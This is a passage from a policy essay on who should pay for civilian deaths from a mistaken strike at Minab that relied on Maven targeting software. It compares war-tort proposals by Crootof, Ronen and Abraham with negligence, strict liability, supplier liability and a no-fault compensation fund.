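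The November elections may matter more than the bill. Democrats won both houses and take control in January 2027, so the members who asked for the Minab findings will be able to subpoena them. A subpoena doesn't need President Trump's signature, though the Pentagon could resist it in court for months. Passing a permanent requirement to keep strike records would be harder, because Trump could veto it.

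## Choosing rules that make the responsible party pay

A cost changes behavior only if a rule shifts it to people who can prevent the next mistake, and those people notice it. If the Pentagon released the whole Minab file, including the warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed, the families would have better evidence but no money. The officers choosing future targets would have no new financial reason to check them.

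*Tort Liability, Combatant Activities, and the Question of Over-Deterrence* (Abraham, 2021) examined whether the threat of paying damages changes what armed forces do. In theory, the threat works only on people who can choose how to act, know what each choice may cost and pay some of that cost themselves. Soldiers under orders have little choice, nobody in a war has reliable information, and the state pays on behalf of its ministers and officers. Abraham surveyed 320 Israeli combatants and interviewed 13 politicians, senior officers and government lawyers. He concluded that liability does too little to deter them. His evidence is only suggestive because he asked about hypothetical claims in one country.

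American courts have instead worried that liability could make soldiers too cautious. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), brought by relatives of people killed on the Iranian airliner, the court said Congress did not want soldiers to "exercise great caution" when a battle might call for boldness.

Claims did have one clear effect in Israel, where government lawyers and politicians responded by widening the state's immunity. A liability rule can therefore annoy a government enough that it weakens the rule, even if the rule never costs an officer anything.

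### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

A liability rule does the most good when it charges whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi began developing this idea in the 1960s. If one party could prevent an accident by spending $50 on a safety check and another would have to spend $5,000, the rule should charge the first party, who will then prefer to pay for the check.

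Several parties can cheaply reduce the risk from stale data. The Defense Intelligence Agency can correct an entry once, which protects the building whenever later planners use the data. A command can review a target for about $50, under the earlier assumptions. The supplier can make the software flag old entries, at an assumed cost of $1.5 million. That is $115 for each of the 13,000 targets in the Iran campaign, but only $15 each over 100,000 targets. The flag works only if officers heed it. This supports the earlier division of responsibility, in which the government answers for the data and the supplier for how its software handles it.

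The developer can usually fix a faulty model most cheaply, because it has the test results and one repair helps every customer. A reviewer can't see why a model labels tractors as tanks. But the Pentagon led the training of Maven's vision models, so the government should pay some of that cost. The military should also pay if it uses a model over snow after the supplier warned that it had tested the model only in deserts.

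Only the military can give reviewers more time, so the cost of hurried review should fall on the command that set the pace, or on the defence secretary's budget if the secretary cut the staff. An officer with 20 seconds per target can't extend that time, and charging the supplier would only make the software more expensive.

Iran could also have reduced the danger at Minab by moving the school away from the base. The international lawyer Yaël Ronen notes in *Avoid or compensate?* that the laws of war require a party under attack to keep civilians away from military sites as far as feasible. If this reduces what the US owes, the two governments should settle the difference between themselves, because the children did not choose where to go to school.

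### From autonomous weapons to war torts

*War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) begins with an autonomous vessel that mistakes a cruise ship for a warship and sinks it. This is the accountability gap again, since there may be no one to convict. Crootof rejects making negligence a war crime, because lethal accidents are so common in war that every commander would become a criminal. She proposes that the state pay instead. In this first version of her proposal, a "war tort" is a serious breach of the laws of war for which a state owes reparation, whether or not any individual is guilty.

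She wants strict liability for autonomous weapons, so the state would pay however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a victim could almost never prove which programmer, manufacturer or commander was careless, and a state that took reasonable care would pay nothing even if it had no good reason to use the weapon. Strict liability gives the state a reason to use the weapon less often as well as more carefully. The state could still defend itself by proving that the victim knowingly took an unreasonable risk.

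This version would not help the Minab families much. Crootof suggested that negligence might suit weapons that are not autonomous, and at Minab a person approved the strike. The families might therefore have to prove carelessness using documents that the Pentagon won't release. *War Torts, Autonomous Weapon Systems, and Liability*, a student note in the Cardozo Law Review, would extend a limited form of strict liability to semi-autonomous weapons, which a person can operate or override. Even that rule might not cover Maven if a court decided that targeting software is not a weapon.

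Crootof's second article, *War Torts* (2022), goes much further by proposing that states pay for civilian harm from lawful attacks as well as unlawful ones. The type of weapon would then no longer decide whether a family had a claim. *The Case for War Torts* (2022) explains that claims between governments seldom bring money to individual victims, and that war-crimes courts can't make up for this. By December 2022, the International Criminal Court had ordered reparations in three cases, and only one order required individual payments that matched people's losses. The convicted man in that case couldn't afford them, so a trust fund that relied largely on voluntary contributions had to help pay.

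Many fatal mistakes are lawful. The Pentagon's manual says that poor military judgment does not by itself breach the duty to take precautions. Crootof expects a war torts system to collect reports of harm in one place, which would help armies learn from their mistakes. According to Abraham's *Frameworks for Accountability* (2023), Crootof doubts that the payments themselves would directly make states more careful. If she is right, the reports may protect more civilians than the payments do.

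Crootof (2023), in *Implementing War Torts*, sets out the decisions that somebody building such a system would face. Most of them matter a great deal for a case like Minab:

| Decision | Options | Effect on the Minab families |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | Tribunal, claims commission, victims' fund, a mixture, or national courts | A commission could pay sooner; a tribunal might find out more about the decision |
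| Claimants | Victims, their government, or an independent representative | If only Iran could claim, the families would depend on it to pass on the money |
| Liability | Strict, or only for a lack of reasonable care | Strict liability would spare them from proving what officers knew |
| Causation | How direct the link to the attack must be | A narrow test could exclude later illness and lost schooling |
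| Defences | Which excuses reduce or defeat a claim | The US might point to the base beside the school |
| Remedies | Money, and possibly an apology or a public finding | Money alone would leave them without an explanation |

Crootof's 2016 article describes the independent representative, an official who, like a prosecutor, could sue a state on behalf of victims who couldn't afford to, even if their own government preferred to stay silent. In 2022 she also described a mixed system, similar to the compensation fund for the attacks of 11 September 2001, in which victims choose between a fairly quick payment and a lawsuit. That would suit Minab well, because a parent with medical bills could take the payment, while one who most wanted to know why the missiles were fired could sue.

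### Paying for lawful harm

*Remarks by Brian L. Cox* (2023) quotes an argument for also compensating civilians harmed by lawful attacks. If an army must pay only for unlawful harm, a civilian whose house it targeted gets compensation, while a neighbour whose house it destroyed as permissible collateral damage gets nothing, even though both need housing equally.

Ronen (2009) compares an army's existing duty to take precautions to a negligence rule, because the army is at fault only if it takes too little care. Unlike under ordinary negligence, an army may know for certain that an attack will kill civilians and still not be at fault. Ronen calls it "morally unsatisfactory" that the victim then bears the loss. She studies an alternative, "quasi-strict" liability, under which the army pays for the injury but has not broken the law by causing it.

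Ronen does not think the payment rule's moral appeal is enough to justify it. Money can't undo a death, so a rule that led to more deaths could leave civilians worse off overall. The rule gives armies some reason to attack less, but an army that pays the same for lawful and unlawful attacks may care less about whether an attack is lawful. She concludes that the rule would need fine-tuning. One adjustment would be to pay every family at the same rate and charge the army double when the attack was unlawful. The extra money could go into the fund's reserves.

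Abraham objects that war torts treat war too much like peacetime. Peacetime law generally forbids people to injure each other, but armies at war have authority to do so, and he thinks it is contradictory to permit collateral damage and then treat it as a wrong that requires repair. He would require payment only for breaches of the laws of war, and under international law he would give the claim to the victim's state. His objection to calling lawful harm a tort is reasonable, but it is much weaker against Ronen's version, because a government can compensate people for a loss without calling the loss a wrong. Abraham accepts that a no-fault scheme could operate alongside a system for correcting wrongs.

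The case for paying is especially strong when a state chooses to fight. *Compensating Collateral Damage in Elective International Conflict* (Reisman, 2013) focuses on such wars. A government that can choose when to attack can also set aside money for the civilians it expects to hurt.

### Five rules compared

| Rule | Who pays first | Who pays in the end | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability of the state | The treasury | Taxpayers | The command notices nothing, and the state may deny the strike |
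| Negligence | The state or supplier, once the victim proves carelessness | Taxpayers or the supplier; victims who can't prove it | The evidence is secret |
| Supplier liability | The supplier | The supplier, or its customers through higher prices | It charges the supplier for mistakes that only the military could prevent |
| No-fault fund with a levy | The fund | Taxpayers if the levy is on strikes; suppliers or their customers if it is on contracts | A flat levy doesn't reward checking, and one disaster can empty the fund |
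| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The supplier through premiums, then usually its customers | Insurers exclude war or can't judge the risk |

A negligence rule treats a command as careless if it skips a check that was worthwhile, judged by roughly the same test as the earlier formula for review. This gives the command a good reason to check if victims can obtain the evidence. The rule doesn't help victims of mistakes made despite reasonable care.

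The practical difference between negligence and strict liability depends on the size of the payments. Suppose a force checks every target properly and still gets one strike in 500 wrong, killing five civilians each time. Under a negligence rule, it would owe nothing, whether it carried out 1,000 strikes or 10,000. Under strict liability at $150,000 per death, it would owe an average of $1,500 per strike. That is less than a thousandth of the price of a Tomahawk missile, so no commander would order fewer strikes to avoid it. At the $14.2 million value of a statistical life, the average would be $142,000, which might affect the decision. Strict liability at ordinary compensation rates is therefore much better at getting families paid than at reducing the number of strikes.

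Holding suppliers liable for a faulty model makes sense if victims can prove the fault. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) explains why proving it would be difficult with autonomous weapons. The software is complex, there may be no similar product to compare it with, and killing civilians does not by itself show a defect. *Hencely v. Fluor* has since narrowed contractors' legal immunities, but these technical obstacles remain.

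Compulsory insurance would protect families if a small supplier went bankrupt. An insurer might also demand test results before offering cover and charge more for a product that didn't show how old its data was. But the insurer would need strike records to set a sensible premium, and a single war could produce claims against many of its customers at once. If the government promised to cover the largest losses, insurers would have less reason to inspect the software.

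The US already has a model for no-fault payments in war. Donilon, Hathaway and Squires (2026) point out in *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* that for 80 years Congress has required employers or the government to compensate civilian contractors for war injuries. A contractor's cook injured by a missile on an American base can have a right to compensation, while a child injured by an American missile has none. They would extend a similar scheme to any civilian harmed by a state's military operations.

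A levy could cover the cost. A levy on software contracts is easy to collect, but the supplier owes the same amount whether the military hits 100 targets or 13,000. A levy on each target hit rises with the number of attacks. It should count targets rather than "strikes", which militaries can define very loosely. The rate should also be lower if someone has recently confirmed what the target is used for. If a command paid $500 for a confirmed target and $20,000 for any other, it could save $19,500 by spending $50 on staff time to check. The strike record would have to show what the reviewer checked, because otherwise staff could just tick a box.

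The fund also needs reserves. At the average of $1,500 from the example above, a levy on the 13,000 targets in Iran would raise $19.5 million. Paying $150,000 for each of the 157 people killed at Minab would take $23.55 million, so compensation for the deaths at one building would exhaust the fund for the whole campaign. The treasury would have to guarantee the claims the fund couldn't pay.

The best arrangement is probably a fund that pays families regardless of who was at fault, then recovers the money from the party responsible. Families would not have to wait while the Pentagon and a supplier dispute who was to blame. The fund should also pay before allies settle which of them fired, because *Compensation for civilian casualties in armed conflicts and theory of liability* finds that states in the same operation coordinate their compensation poorly. Human Rights Watch argues that no-fault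 compensation is not accountability, because it doesn't punish anyone or deter further harm. Recovering the money afterwards partly answers this objection, but only if the party responsible can't pass the cost on to someone else.

### What each party would bear

In an invented case, a mistaken strike kills ten people. Each death costs the family $250,000, including lost support. The taxpayer-financed fund pays $150,000 per death. It later finds that a supplier knowingly hid the age of the target data, and it recovers 20% of its payments from that supplier. When the contract is renewed, the supplier raises its price enough to get back two-thirds of what it repaid.

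| Stage | Families bear | Taxpayers bear | Supplier bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the strike | $2.5 million | $0 | $0 |
| After the fund pays | $1 million | $1.5 million | $0 |
| After the fund recovers 20% | $1 million | $1.2 million | $300,000 |
| After the supplier raises its price | $1 million | $1.4 million | $100,000 |

Every row adds up to $2.5 million. The supplier was responsible for a fifth of the payout and ends up bearing a fifteenth.

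For other cases, let *n* be the number of deaths, *L* the loss per death, *P* the payment, *s* the share recovered from the supplier and *t* the share of that money the supplier passes on. Then

- families bear *n × (L − P)*;
- taxpayers bear *n × P × (1 − s + s × t)*; and
- the supplier bears *n × P × s × (1 − t)*.

The value of *t* depends mostly on competition. If every supplier pays the same levy, they can all raise their prices. A charge that only one supplier owes is harder to pass on, because a rival can offer a lower price. But if Maven's permanent status keeps the military from switching suppliers, Palantir could pass on almost all of the charge. The Pentagon could forbid Palantir to bill the charge as a cost, but under a fixed-price contract the supplier can ask for a higher price next time and give another reason. Keeping a second supplier capable of taking over would probably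 work better, though it also costs money.

With the same rates and losses, the Minab families would receive $23.55 million and still bear $15.7 million of their losses. Nobody has shown that a supplier was at fault, so for now taxpayers would pay the full amount. If the fund later recovered 20% from Palantir, the company would owe $4.71 million, less than 2% of a year's Maven revenue at the contract's ceiling. A real fund would also need rates for injuries, because without them a child who needed lifelong care would receive nothing.

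### Objections and replies

Any international tribunal depends on states accepting it, and the most powerful states probably won't. In 2016 only 72 of the UN's 193 members accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and the United States, Russia, China and France were not among them. By then governments had also negotiated more than a dozen treaties on liability for cross-border pollution, but few had taken effect.

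Crootof replies that states may object to admitting guilt more than to paying. The US paid compensation over the Iranian airliner without accepting fault, and a court that dealt only with torts would let other states do the same. She also argues that states should prefer such a court to the likely alternative, in which public anger after a disaster leads courts to stretch criminal law. The first argument is fairly convincing, but the second assumes that someone could put a powerful country's officers on trial.

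*War Reparations* (Hathaway, Mills and Poston, 2023) considers how to make an unwilling state pay. Sovereign immunity is an obstacle to seizing Russia's frozen assets for Ukraine, so the paper turns to countermeasures, steps that would normally be unlawful but that a state may take in response to another state's breach. This could work against Russia because Western countries hold so much of its money. Iran has no similar leverage over the United States. For Minab, an American statute is more realistic because Congress could create a fund without any other government's agreement, though it would also have to ensure that sanctions didn't block the payments.

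A rich army might also treat a $150,000 payment as permission to do harm. Crootof quotes the legal scholar John Coffee's distinction that "tort law prices, while criminal law prohibits". But most families now receive nothing, so even a low price would be an increase. The greater danger is that a government pays and then closes the investigation. A family that accepts money from the fund should therefore still be able to give evidence or complain to a prosecutor.

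Enemies may also inflate claims. If the fund had paid for the 168 deaths in Iran's early toll instead of the 156 in the prosecutor's later figure, it would have overpaid by $1.8 million, or about 8%. It could avoid most such errors by paying only for named victims whom an independent source confirms. Some honest families would then struggle to prove their claims, particularly those who fled without documents, so the fund should accept witnesses and photographs too. The military shouldn't decide the claims. Abraham found that as the conflict with the Palestinians worsened, Israeli officials began to see Palestinian lawsuits as a form of warfare, and officials who see claimants that way are unlikely to judge them fairly.

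Suppliers may threaten to leave. The Heritage Foundation's *The Defense Base Act and Contractor Liability* warns that unmanageable liability could drive contractors out of US government work. That paper covers claims by contractors' own employees, but a small software company could reasonably fear a claim larger than its assets. Capping what the fund recovers would help, as long as the fund still paid the families in full. The warning is less persuasive for Palantir, which sold Maven to Poland seven months after *Hencely* narrowed its legal protection. A charge of under 2% of annual contract revenue is also a weak reason to give up the rest.

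The hardest objection to answer is that commanders are not affected when the treasury pays. Congress could take part of each payment from the budget of the command that approved the strike. The command might then deny more claims or cut the staff who look for civilians, so outsiders would have to count the dead and Congress would have to protect the budget for civilian-harm staff. A command that promptly reported its own mistake could pay less. Officers may still care more about promotion than money, so the people who decide promotions should see how many wrong strikes an officer approved and which checks the officer skipped.

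### What the UN talks would cover

Governments have agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, but the rules may not cover systems like Maven. The agreement came on 21 November 2026 at a UN arms conference in Geneva, after 13 years of discussion, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The US had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

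A rule limited to autonomous weapons would cover an armed drone that chose its own target, but not software that recommends a school as a target to an officer who then approves the strike. But this could depend on the definition. Human Rights Watch defines fully autonomous weapons by their lack of "meaningful human control". If negotiators applied that test to the whole targeting process, a 20-second approval might not count as control, and the rules could cover some uses of decision-support software. If any human approval is enough, a military could avoid the rules by adding a brief approval step.

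Rules on how armies may use a weapon don't automatically entitle victims to compensation. Crootof suggested a general treaty on autonomous weapons with a separate protocol on liability, which could require states to let victims sue. Without that protocol, a state could break the treaty's rules and still owe victims nothing directly. Negotiators could include decision-support systems in the protocol even if the main treaty left them out. Suppliers' contracts, indemnities and prices would remain a matter for national law.
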